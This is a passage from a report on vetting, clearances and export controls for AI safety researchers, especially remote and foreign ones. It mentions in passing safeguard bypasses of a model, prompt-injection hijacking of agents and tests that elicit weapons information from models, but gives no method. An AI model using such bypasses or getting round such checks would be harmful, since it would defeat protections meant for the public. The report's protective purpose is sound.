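The strictest limits on home-based researchers come from the rules about rooms and networks. A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier with soundproofing and radio shielding. Wireless devices are forbidden, and so are windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two interlocking doors so the company can verify them before they go further. No ordinary home could meet these requirements, and the researcher would also need a second authorised person there at all times.

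The network that holds covered models has no connection to any outside network, so researchers cannot study a covered model from home, even through a controlled interface. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows "remote office locations", but these are offices away from the data centre that meet the same physical rules.

SenL-1 and SenL-2 could suit home-based work on public models, published research or internal material that falls outside SL5 protection. SenL-3 probably could too, since a person can report foreign contacts and limit second jobs from anywhere. But none of these levels would let a researcher open a covered model at home.

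Someone who lives far away could also pass the interviews for SenL-4, but could use the protected systems only on escorted visits. A SenL-5 custodian has to do the protected part of the job in a Red Zone. Because the level belongs to the position, a company would have little reason to assign SenL-4 or SenL-5 to a fully remote job, so SenL-3 is probably the highest level such a job would get.

A remote researcher could still contribute to work on covered models. They might write test questions at home and send them to the company, which would screen them for hidden attacks in a separate staging area before staff on site ran the test. Getting the results back would be harder, because the draft counts the outputs of covered models among the assets to protect. An attacker could use them to train a copy of the model. The company might be able to share a summary score, but a researcher who needs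 to read the transcripts to see why a safeguard failed would have to travel to the site.

Research on a model's internals has to run in a "Weight Enclave", an inner part of the network where nobody may write and run code interactively. All code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters. Researchers in this field often run a small experiment, look at the result and change the code, so the rule would slow down people on site as well as remote researchers.

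Companies that haven't adopted SL5 could use a lighter ladder, such as the one Just Security proposes for foreign staff at US companies. It would require only a check of immigration status and a search of restricted-party lists for most employees. A deeper review of foreign ties would apply to people who query unreleased models or test whether those models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This review would cover regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial links.

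The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest vetting, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks. This ladder suits remote researchers better than the SL5 draft because its middle rung doesn't require work in a particular room. A home-based tester could qualify for access to an unreleased model after a review of their contacts, though the company would have to accept the risk that someone photographs the screen.

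### Doubts about private vetting

The Task Force calls its five levels the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearance programmes. It concedes that private vetting is inherently limited, and lists as an open question whether such vetting can ever be enough for SL5. Companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers.

This doubt seems justified. Private investigators work mostly from public records, the applicant's own answers and interviews with people who agree to talk. An operation with a budget of $1 billion can prepare all three in advance. It can also wait and approach someone who has already been hired. Nevo's list of ways to attack an AI company through its people includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate, and a pre-employment check mainly addresses the last of these.

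The law also limits what companies can do after hiring. The Task Force isn't sure its monitoring would be feasible under California's privacy and reporting laws, or under an Illinois law that restricts the use of biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans.

A working copy of the standard from June 2026 gives government a larger role. It is still numbered version 0.1 and was last updated on 4 June (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). Its vetting page, *Personnel Screening* (SL5 Task Force), describes vetting at the highest tiers as "an active area of research" and offers two paths.

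A company could formally partner with a government, whose investigators and officials would vet its staff. The SL5 Task Force expects this to give the strongest assurance, but it requires a willing government and perhaps new legislation. Alternatively, a company could use the SenL levels without government participation. The rescreening intervals of 18 to 13 months apply only to companies that use SenL, since a government partner would follow its own reinvestigation rules.

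The March guidance on screening presented the private ladder as the standard method and government involvement as something companies might need to add. The June wording presents government partnership as a better alternative from the start. It also drops the "Private SF-86" and the interviews from the short guidance. This may be only an editorial change, because the detailed procedures belong in the separate SenL framework. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, from the same working copy, still includes interviews at the top two levels.

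The revision didn't settle the harder questions. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, also from June, leaves unresolved whether private vetting is sufficient, how to screen people who aren't US citizens, and whether monitoring is legal in some states. A remote researcher abroad could run into all of these problems at once.

### Government help with vetting

Nevo had already argued for a government role in 2025, proposing that CISA work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people for US clearances, to design screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. Nevo accepts that this may require exceptions to employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Private companies run most American nuclear power plants, but federal rules require them to screen workers before giving them unescorted access.

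The nuclear example shows that a government can require private employers to vet their staff. But a power plant's workers come to the site, and many have lived in the United States long enough to leave records there. A similar system for AI companies would work best for American staff in American offices, and would need arrangements with other governments to cover many people beyond that group.

In early June 2026, the Trump administration's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies to secure advanced AI. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, says these partnerships could include help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint exercises that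 simulate attacks. About a week later, the Commerce Department temporarily restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models.

Government agencies could search files that no private investigator can see. They might know that an applicant's former employer is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Just Security argues that their help could also reduce the conflict with California's disclosure law, because the government would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

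A recommendation given without reasons would be hard for the candidate to challenge, and even the company might not know the reason for a refusal. Someone the government had confused with another person of the same name would have less chance of correcting the mistake than under ICRAA. The agencies would need an appeals process and rules about what a company may do with a negative answer. Otherwise, a company that received a vague warning would probably reject the candidate to be safe.

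The benefit for researchers abroad is also uncertain. US agencies may know a great deal about a person with links to a rival state's weapons programme but almost nothing about a machine-learning graduate in Nairobi. If the agencies have no information on a candidate, the company must again rely on referees and interviews. Because the memorandum is about partnerships with companies, a small safety non-profit in London would probably have to ask its own government for help.

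The 120 days ended in early October 2026. It is unclear whether any company has yet used help under the memorandum to vet an applicant. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging Washington to treat security at the leading AI companies as a national responsibility rather than leave it to the companies as a business decision.

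## Government clearances and the hiring rules of AI safety institutes

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust someone with classified or similarly protected information. Officials can search police and intelligence files before they grant one, which a company using a private scheme such as SenL can't do. Government safety institutes can use clearances for their own staff, but their rules about nationality, residence and office attendance can exclude a researcher abroad before anyone looks at their character.

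### From sponsor to decision

Applicants for a clearance need a sponsor. In Britain the sponsor, usually the employer's human resources or security officer, has to open the application, according to the government's guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. The sponsor confirms that the job needs a clearance and that the employer has finished its basic pre-employment checks. In the United States the sponsor is a federal agency or a company with government approval to do classified work. A researcher therefore can't get a clearance before finding a job, and a small non-profit without classified work can't get its staff cleared as a precaution.

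The applicant fills in a questionnaire about their family, past addresses, jobs and convictions, and at higher clearance levels about their finances. Investigators then compare the answers with other records. In Britain, UK Security Vetting (UKSV) may search crime and security databases, ask credit agencies for information and contact referees.

For the highest of the main British clearance levels, a trained officer also interviews the applicant for about three hours. The questions cover loyalty, family, debts, drugs, foreign travel, political views and anything that could expose the person to blackmail. Most of these interviews take place by video, so questioning this thorough can be done remotely.

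Officials then decide whether any problem they found is serious enough to justify refusing the clearance. They consider how grave the conduct was, how often it happened, why it happened and whether someone could use it to put pressure on the applicant. Admitting a problem helps, and lying about it can itself be a reason for refusal. Applicants who are refused may never learn why. Employees and contractors can appeal within the organisation and then to an independent panel, but job applicants without an offer can't.

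The vetting agency, UKSV, doesn't always make the final decision. The minister Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Public Appointments* that departments remain accountable for appointments and for the risks they accept. The Prime Minister had just ordered a review of the most intensive level of vetting, including cases where departments may have overridden UKSV's recommendation. According to the *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026), the review followed the case of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington.

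Britain and the United States both continue vetting people after granting a clearance, but in different ways. Britain relies heavily on self-reporting. Holders of the highest main level of clearance complete a yearly appraisal form, according to *Aftercare and existing clearances*, and *Change of personal circumstances* requires all holders to report events such as a new partner or a change of nationality. The United States uses continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to anything new. The US government now also reports how many people without clearances it has enrolled in continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs' *Customer Experience Takes Central Stage in Security Clearance Reform* (2026), because many staff with access to sensitive systems never handle classified material.

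### What the British levels examine

The four levels that matter most for AI safety work build on one another. The first, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), is a check by the employer, not formally a clearance. The table follows the government's *National security vetting* guidance. "Unspent" convictions are those a person normally still has to disclose to an employer.

| Level | What it examines | What it is for | Longest gap before review |
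|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Identity, right to work in the UK, employment history, unspent convictions | Ordinary government information, marked OFFICIAL | None set |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Adds a security questionnaire, the employer's own records, spent convictions and the files of the Security Service (MI5) | Work near people, places or information that terrorists might target | 10 years |
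| Security Check (SC) | Adds credit and financial history | Regular access to SECRET material, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | 10 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Adds a full review of finances, the long interview and enquiries with referees | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | 7 years |

Some contractors have shorter gaps between reviews, and an employer can order an early review at any time. The CTC's weakness for AI work is that it doesn't include a credit check, so it could easily miss the kind of debts that led some American spies to sell secrets. SC would be more likely to reveal such debts.

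### Years of residence

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tells applicants on its *Careers* page that CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV at least ten. The minister Oppong-Asare (2025) explained to Parliament in *Civil Servants* that investigators need this history to carry out meaningful checks. British police and credit files contain very little about someone who arrived last month, so a clean search would be weak evidence. The rule applies regardless of loyalty, and it also affects British citizens who have lived abroad.

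The required length of UK residence varies from page to page. Oppong-Asare gave three years as the recommended minimum for CTC. UK AISI asks for five years for SC in its recent adverts. For DV, an August 2026 advert for its chemical and biological team gives "around 10 years", while UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* form for the same team gives five of the last ten, including one unbroken year. Someone who has lived in Britain for six years would therefore meet the form's requirement but not the advert's.

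The numbers in these rules may be flexible, since most of the rules include the word "usually" or "normally". The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asked applicants for one DV post to confirm that they had lived in the UK for ten years. Those who couldn't had to explain where they had lived and why, which suggests that a gap doesn't lead to automatic rejection.

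### Hiring at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, and it sponsors visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or permanent residence. The researcher in Nairobi from the earlier examples would meet even these stricter rules if they were a Kenyan citizen, because Kenya belongs to the Commonwealth.

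All successful candidates need a criminal record check and Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC). Recent arrivals in the UK can get BPSS clearance, but the employer must obtain documents about anyone who spent six months or more abroad in the previous three years.

Beyond this baseline, UK AISI's requirements depend on the team. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed in September 2026, named no clearance above BPSS and was open to applicants of any nationality. A July advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, made the appointment conditional on SC. An August advert for the Chem-Bio team, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, required SC and then DV. Another post in that team, *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, was open only to British nationals, including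 dual nationals. An older advert for the team, *Research Scientist*, described DV as "largely restricted to UK nationals".

These levels don't closely match the harm that a leak could do. The misuse red team looks for ways around the safeguards of leading AI models, and a working bypass for a dangerous capability is among the most sensitive things a safety researcher can produce. Yet the team asked for the least vetting in its advert. This is probably because clearances mainly protect the government's own secrets. The chemical and biological team expects to work closely with the security services and probably sees their classified material, while the red team can do much of its work with material from AI companies. An AI company therefore can't assume that everyone who tests its safeguards at a government institute has a high clearance.

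Attendance rules exclude most remote researchers even from posts that need little vetting. UK AISI offers hybrid work but mentions only "occasional" remote work from abroad. Its biological-models researcher must live in the UK, work at least nine days a fortnight and spend at least three days a week in the London office. Someone working the minimum nine days can therefore work from home on at most three of them.

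Suppose the researcher in Nairobi gets a visa and moves to London at the start of 2027. If everything else goes well, they could almost immediately join a team that requires only BPSS. They would become eligible for CTC in 2029 or 2030, depending on which official figure applies, and for SC between 2029 and 2032. They might not become eligible for DV until 2037.

### The US levels and the thirteen guidelines

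The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much a leak could damage national security. People need further approval to see some intelligence, called "sensitive compartmented information" (SCI), and those who have both a Top Secret clearance and SCI approval write "TS/SCI" on their CVs. The government also vets people for moderate-risk and high-risk posts that involve no classified material.

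US clearances are for citizens, but Executive Order 12968, which governs access to classified information, lets an agency give limited access to a foreigner with special expertise if there is a compelling reason. The agency can share only material that the United States could release to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to investigate the person's previous ten years. Someone who has spent those years in a country that won't cooperate would probably fail the last condition.

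Officials judge applicants under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), in force since 2017, which contains thirteen guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct
- finances
- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

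Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and facts that reduce it. A relative in China raises concern under "foreign influence", for example, but officials also consider how close the relationship is and whether it could create a conflict of interest. They are supposed to weigh the whole person, though they must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. A private employer could borrow most of this structure, but employment law restricts the questions about health and national origin.

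A refusal rate would be a poor measure of how open this system is to researchers with international careers. It counts only people whom an employer has sponsored, so it leaves out everyone who couldn't apply because of their citizenship and, in Britain, everyone whom the residence rules discouraged from applying.

### Processing times

In the third quarter of the US fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days, ClearanceJobs reports. The paperwork to start the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 for the decision. Two quarters earlier, a Top Secret clearance took 227 days and a Secret clearance 156, though ClearanceJobs notes that those figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases. More complicated cases can take a year or longer, and a researcher who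 has lived in several countries is likely to have one.

According to the government's quarterly progress report, the *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, clearance investigations are the fastest in over a decade, at 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret. Investigators aren't the main bottleneck, and the full wait is much longer because these figures leave out the time taken to decide whether to grant the clearance. Clearance figures in general also warrant some caution, since Congress's audit office, GAO, found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed were unreliable.

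Less is public about current waits in Britain. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that UKSV had missed its targets for routine cases every month since August 2021. Those targets were 25 days for CTC and SC, and 95 days for DV. *Defence* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that UKSV was meeting its targets by April 2026, but the minister declined to give detailed performance data.

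Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, reported in November 2026 that the median case over the previous year took 21 business days at the lowest clearance level and 184 (about eight and a half months) at the highest. Priority cases at the highest level took 84 business days.

Because of these waits, an institute that wants cleared people for a short test before a model's release has to get them cleared long in advance or hire people who already hold a clearance.

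### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, sits within NIST and sometimes hires only people who already hold a clearance. For a 2026 post testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, it accepted only applicants with a current TS/SCI clearance, because the work needs immediate access to classified intelligence. A copy of a CAISI advert on a job site also lists SCI for a post leading work on chemical and biological tests. UK AISI, by contrast, promises in its adverts to sponsor successful candidates. Requiring an existing clearance saves months but limits the field to people whom another agency or contractor has already sponsored, and few academic AI researchers will be among them.

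CAISI doesn't ask for a clearance in every security role. Its agent security team studies attacks on AI systems that act on a user's behalf, such as hijacking them with hidden instructions. For this team, CAISI asked for general suitability for federal employment, drug testing and a confidential financial disclosure, but didn't mention a clearance. The job is still closed to foreigners. The US government reserves most civil service posts for citizens, and a job site's copy of the advert, CAISI's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*, is labelled "U.S. Citizen Only".

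A foreign researcher might have a better chance outside the civil service. In December 2025 CAISI invited experts to work with it as guest researchers or through non-profits, as well as in federal jobs. It has offices in San Francisco and Washington.

The guest route became less certain in 2026. Sources in Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) said NIST planned to limit foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to two years of lab access, with a possible third. The acting director would have to approve each agreement personally. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* describes a plan to start by reviewing people from "high-risk" countries, including China, Iran and Russia, and to finish the remaining reviews by the end of the year.

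On 6 March the acting director emailed staff that there was "no explicit ban" on foreign research associates and no mandatory time limit, Boulder Reporting Lab later reported. Managers had announced the first policies only by word of mouth, so researchers had no written rule to compare with the email. The reports concern NIST's laboratories in Colorado and Maryland, and it is unclear how the reviews affected CAISI's guests. But a researcher deciding whether to move to the United States for such a post would have to allow for the rules changing again.

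### Brussels and Canberra

The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission and follows its staff rules. Contract staff have to live within reach of their workplace. They also normally have to be citizens of an EU country, although the Commission can make exceptions. A British or Kenyan specialist would therefore usually find it easier to join UK AISI than the AI Office.

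The EU has no vetting service that investigates people across all its member states. If a Commission employee needs access to more sensitive classified information, the authorities of a member state, normally the employee's own, investigate the employee, and the Commission relies on their assessment. So two colleagues in the same team may have gone through somewhat different checks.

Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025 and placed it within the federal government. Under Australian law, an agency can employ a non-citizen as a public servant only if the agency head considers it appropriate. Security clearances also normally require citizenship and a background that the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) can check.

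### Why a clearance rarely allows work from home

A clearance covers a person, but classified material also needs an approved room and an approved computer. American intelligence material at the SCI level stays in specially built rooms, and staff leave their phones outside. An ordinary home is unsuitable for this material, as it is for the SL5 draft's Red Zones. Governments sometimes build a secure room in a very senior official's home, but they are unlikely to do so for a researcher.

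These facilities are expensive for small organisations even on business premises. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, the US advisory committee on classified work in industry, an official described a cheaper arrangement in which universities and small contractors use a service provider's systems for Secret and Top Secret work (NISPPAC, 2026). This could help a safety non-profit that can't afford its own facility, but its staff would still need clearances and couldn't do the classified work from home.

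Cleared people can still do unclassified work at home. The biological-models post at UK AISI, for example, requires DV but allows some home working. Researchers abroad could also write tests for an institute, as they could for a company under the SL5 draft, while cleared colleagues handle the classified details.

### Moving between countries

A clearance belongs to the sponsor, not the person who holds it. When a British holder leaves the job, the sponsor has to tell UKSV. A new employer in the British system can ask to transfer the clearance if the new job needs one and the clearance isn't too old, but the holder can't use it as a credential at a private company in San Francisco. If the company can confirm the past clearance, it could at most treat it as evidence that the person once passed a thorough check.

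Allied governments recognise each other's clearances for some purposes. Under security agreements, one government can confirm to another that its citizen holds a clearance, so that the person can attend a classified meeting or work on a joint project. British SC and DV can also cover material from other countries. Such recognition would suit a UK AISI employee who visits CAISI for a joint test, because the British government remains the employee's sponsor and is still responsible for them.

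An existing clearance helps much less if its holder resigns to join the other country's institute. A British DV holder would still be a foreign national in the US and couldn't apply for CAISI's cyber post without a US clearance. An American with a Top Secret clearance who moved to UK AISI could start in a BPSS post but would need years of British residence for higher levels. Under SEAD 4, work for a foreign government is also a possible security concern, so the London job might complicate a later US clearance application.

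British researchers who have worked abroad can also find it difficult to return. A British citizen who spends four years at an AI company in California may have the experience UK AISI wants but lack the recent UK residence it usually expects for CTC.

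## Export controls on foreign and overseas researchers

US export law restricts who may receive certain technology, based mainly on their location and citizenship. A company may therefore need a US government licence to share its material with a researcher, even one it trusts completely. Officials consider the researcher's character only if the company applies for a licence.

The two relevant sets of US export controls are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the EAR, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department enforces ITAR, which covers defence equipment and related technical data.

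### Exports and deemed exports

An ordinary export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States by any method. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, includes emails, video sessions and cloud downloads among its examples.

A deemed export happens when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. BIS regulations treat this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Someone can release technology by letting the person inspect it or by explaining it aloud.

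According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a green-card holder or a protected person such as a refugee. An engineer who has spent eight years in California on work visas is therefore still a foreign person.

| Researcher | Where they read controlled technology | Treatment under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green-card holder | San Francisco | No export |
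| Kenyan citizen on a work visa | San Francisco | Deemed export to Kenya |
| Kenyan citizen | Nairobi | Export to Kenya |
| Kenyan citizen employed by a British organisation | London | Deemed reexport to Kenya |

The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the country in question. For dual nationals, BIS generally looks at the latest citizenship, so an Indian who becomes British counts as British. The ITAR count every citizenship a person has ever held, so a researcher who gave up Chinese citizenship years ago still counts as Chinese unless they are now a US citizen or permanent resident.

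### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence to send either model abroad or release it to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

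Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its foreign employees also lost access, regardless of any checks they had passed. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but even the highest British security clearance would not have exempted its staff from the order.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China.

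Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country.

It is also doubtful that querying a model counts as receiving an export of it. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could argue that access is an export because a rival can train a copy on enough of the model's answers. But BIS doesn't treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though someone can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

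The case for control is stronger for a model's weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that some outputs could also qualify as controlled technology, though he thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is itself an export.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The decision applied only to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a similar letter could follow for another model or company. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected.

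### Later restrictions

The administration kept influencing who could use new models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that it was dictating which companies could use those from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that lets selected companies use advanced models before public release.

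In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Such a request can keep a British researcher from using a model even if export law would allow access.

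A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop restricted users from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on where the company is headquartered, not on an individual's citizenship, so it has little direct effect on a Chinese researcher at a London non-profit.

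The same rule formally removed the export classification for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had created that classification in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. BIS can still send another company an "is informed" letter, and companies still have no general rule on when a foreign researcher needs a licence to use an unreleased model.

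### Technology control plans

Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have employed foreigners around controlled technology for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see the technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements:

- management commitment
- physical security
- information security
- personnel screening
- training
- self-evaluation

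A university might keep a controlled instrument in a locked room, store its design files on a restricted server and list the people who may use either. According to Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans*, the university's research security office writes these plans with researchers, reviews foreign access and provides the training.

A control plan keeps most staff away from material that would require a licence, so the company has to apply for licences for only a few people. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) allow only one person per application. The company submits the person's passport and visa, its control plan, and a precise description of the work. It also sends a CV that covers military service, past research and publications, and explains any gaps.

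Officials use the CV to judge the risk of diversion, which means the technology reaching unauthorised people or being put to unauthorised uses. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it finds no unacceptable risk and the company accepts conditions such as yearly reports. The company must keep the person away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision.

In a Just Security article on vetting foreign staff, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel recommend that every leading AI company whose foreign employees might see controlled information have a plan for controlling access to it. Such plans in other industries log who opened which stored file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore log what people ask internal models and what the models answer. The logs would discourage misuse and help the company report violations.

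### The substantive-contacts test

For personnel screening, Khawam and Schnabel use a test already available to foreign employers under US rules. Suppose a US company lawfully sends controlled technology to the safety organisation in London, which employs a Kenyan citizen in its office. Showing the employee the technology would normally be a deemed reexport to Kenya. The organisation can do so without a separate licence if the employee has a British security clearance, or if it screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain restricted countries, including China.

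The ITAR version, eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, lists what counts:

- regular travel to such a country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a residence there
- a salary or other continuing payment from it
- other acts that suggest a risk of diversion

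The employer must also have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and must keep the screening records for at least five years. Under both the EAR and the ITAR, nationality alone doesn't prohibit access. But if the employee has substantive contacts with people from the listed countries, the employer must presume a risk of diversion unless US officials decide otherwise.

The test's results depend largely on what the employer counts as contact. If any contact counts, the test would flag a Canadian who writes papers with a colleague in Beijing and a Chinese citizen who regularly phones home. For the test to be useful, someone needs to judge how close each tie is and whether anyone could exploit it.

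The existing exemption under the EAR wouldn't cover many remote researchers. It applies to people employed for at least a year, and to long-term contractors who work full time and only for the organisation, so a six-month fellow or an independent grantee wouldn't qualify. The employer must also share the technology within a country where it operates, so the London organisation couldn't use the exemption to send the technology to someone's home in Nairobi.

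The exemption also does not free a US company from needing licenses for its own foreign staff in the United States. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that these companies use the test, the middle rung of the vetting ladder described earlier, to decide who gets sensitive access. They also want the government to publish a framework in which a person's contacts and conduct usually decide the outcome.

### A dangerous-capability test in San Francisco and Nairobi

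Suppose a Kenyan researcher moves to San Francisco on a work visa to test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon. The researcher asks about a piece of laboratory equipment, and the model replies with a detailed design.

A model's answer may be export-controlled even if the model isn't. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about defence equipment. Every model produced information that was probably controlled under the ITAR in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the information was correct.

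The company first has to classify the design. If the model only repeated a published paper, the EAR don't apply. If it combined scattered facts into something new, the design may be controlled technology, and the company must check whether sending it to Kenya would require a licence. If so, the researcher receives a deemed export by reading the answer, though an American in the same office could read it without a licence. The company is probably the exporter, because it provided the model and controls access to it.

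In practice, the company has to decide whether a researcher may see the model's answer before the model has produced it. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, and a test may produce thousands of answers. The company could get a licence covering the kinds of technology it expects to come up, or have American colleagues read the risky transcripts first.

If a model's answer could include ITAR data, the researcher's nationality matters even more, because the State Department has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel expect that companies would have to exclude Chinese nationals from some tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from using models in general.

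If the researcher goes home and runs the same test from Nairobi, the answer leaves the United States, so it is an ordinary export to Kenya. The company may need a licence for this export. It can't rely on its deemed-export licence for the same technology, because that licence is valid only while the researcher has a valid visa and permission to work in the United States.

Location also matters if the model produces a compiled program, as it might in a cyberattack test. Giving the program to the researcher in San Francisco would not be a deemed export, but sending it to Nairobi could be an export that needs a licence. BIS doesn't count properly encrypted transmission as an export, but the researcher has to decrypt the model's answer to read it, and the company needs the same permission for that as for an export.

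Export controls could weaken safety testing of AI models. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, a company that fears violating them might keep a foreign biologist out of a test and miss a dangerous ability that the biologist would have recognised.

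### Limits based on nationality

The main argument for limiting access by nationality is that a government can pressure its own citizens, including honest ones. In June, the US senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited China's National Intelligence Law when they urged the Energy Department to curb Chinese nationals' access to US national laboratories. Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to the laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), from the news agency IANS. The senators have also introduced the GATE Act, a bill to restrict that access.

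Nationality is also easy to check, while a company can verify only some of a person's foreign ties. The arrest of a Saudi OpenAI employee in October increased concern about foreign staff, although prosecutors had not charged him with espionage, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

Nationality is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants works for a hostile state, and 90% of those applicants hold a particular citizenship, compared with 30% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the chance that an applicant with that citizenship is hostile rises to about 1 in 334. A ban on that citizenship would turn away about 333 honest people for each hostile one. It would also miss the 10% of hostile applicants who hold other citizenships, and a state that knew about the ban could recruit more people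 like them.

A ban on all foreigners would do much more damage. Another article in Lawfare argues that it would lock most of the leading US companies' engineers out of their best models. It would also push other countries towards Chinese models, which Singapore and the United Arab Emirates already use to build some of their own. Khawam and Schnabel add that China is actively recruiting the researchers whom American companies would turn away.

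Citizenship and residency can also change while the risk stays the same. An engineer from Shanghai is no longer subject to the deemed-export rules after getting a green card, even though the Chinese government can still threaten their parents. Reviewing the engineer's actual ties would address that risk directly, so it is a better basis for most access decisions. A nationality limit is easier to defend for raw model weights or tests designed to produce weapons information, where even a 1 in 334 chance of a hostile insider may be too high.

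## A public writing record as evidence about its author

An employer that has never met an applicant may still be able to read ten years of their work. Many AI safety researchers publish papers, share code and argue on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the field's informal discussion takes place. A researcher's public writing record consists of the dated posts, papers, code and comments they have published under one name or pseudonym. An organisation in London can read this record as easily for an applicant in Nairobi as for one in Oxford, which isn't true of police files or credit histories.

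### What a record can show

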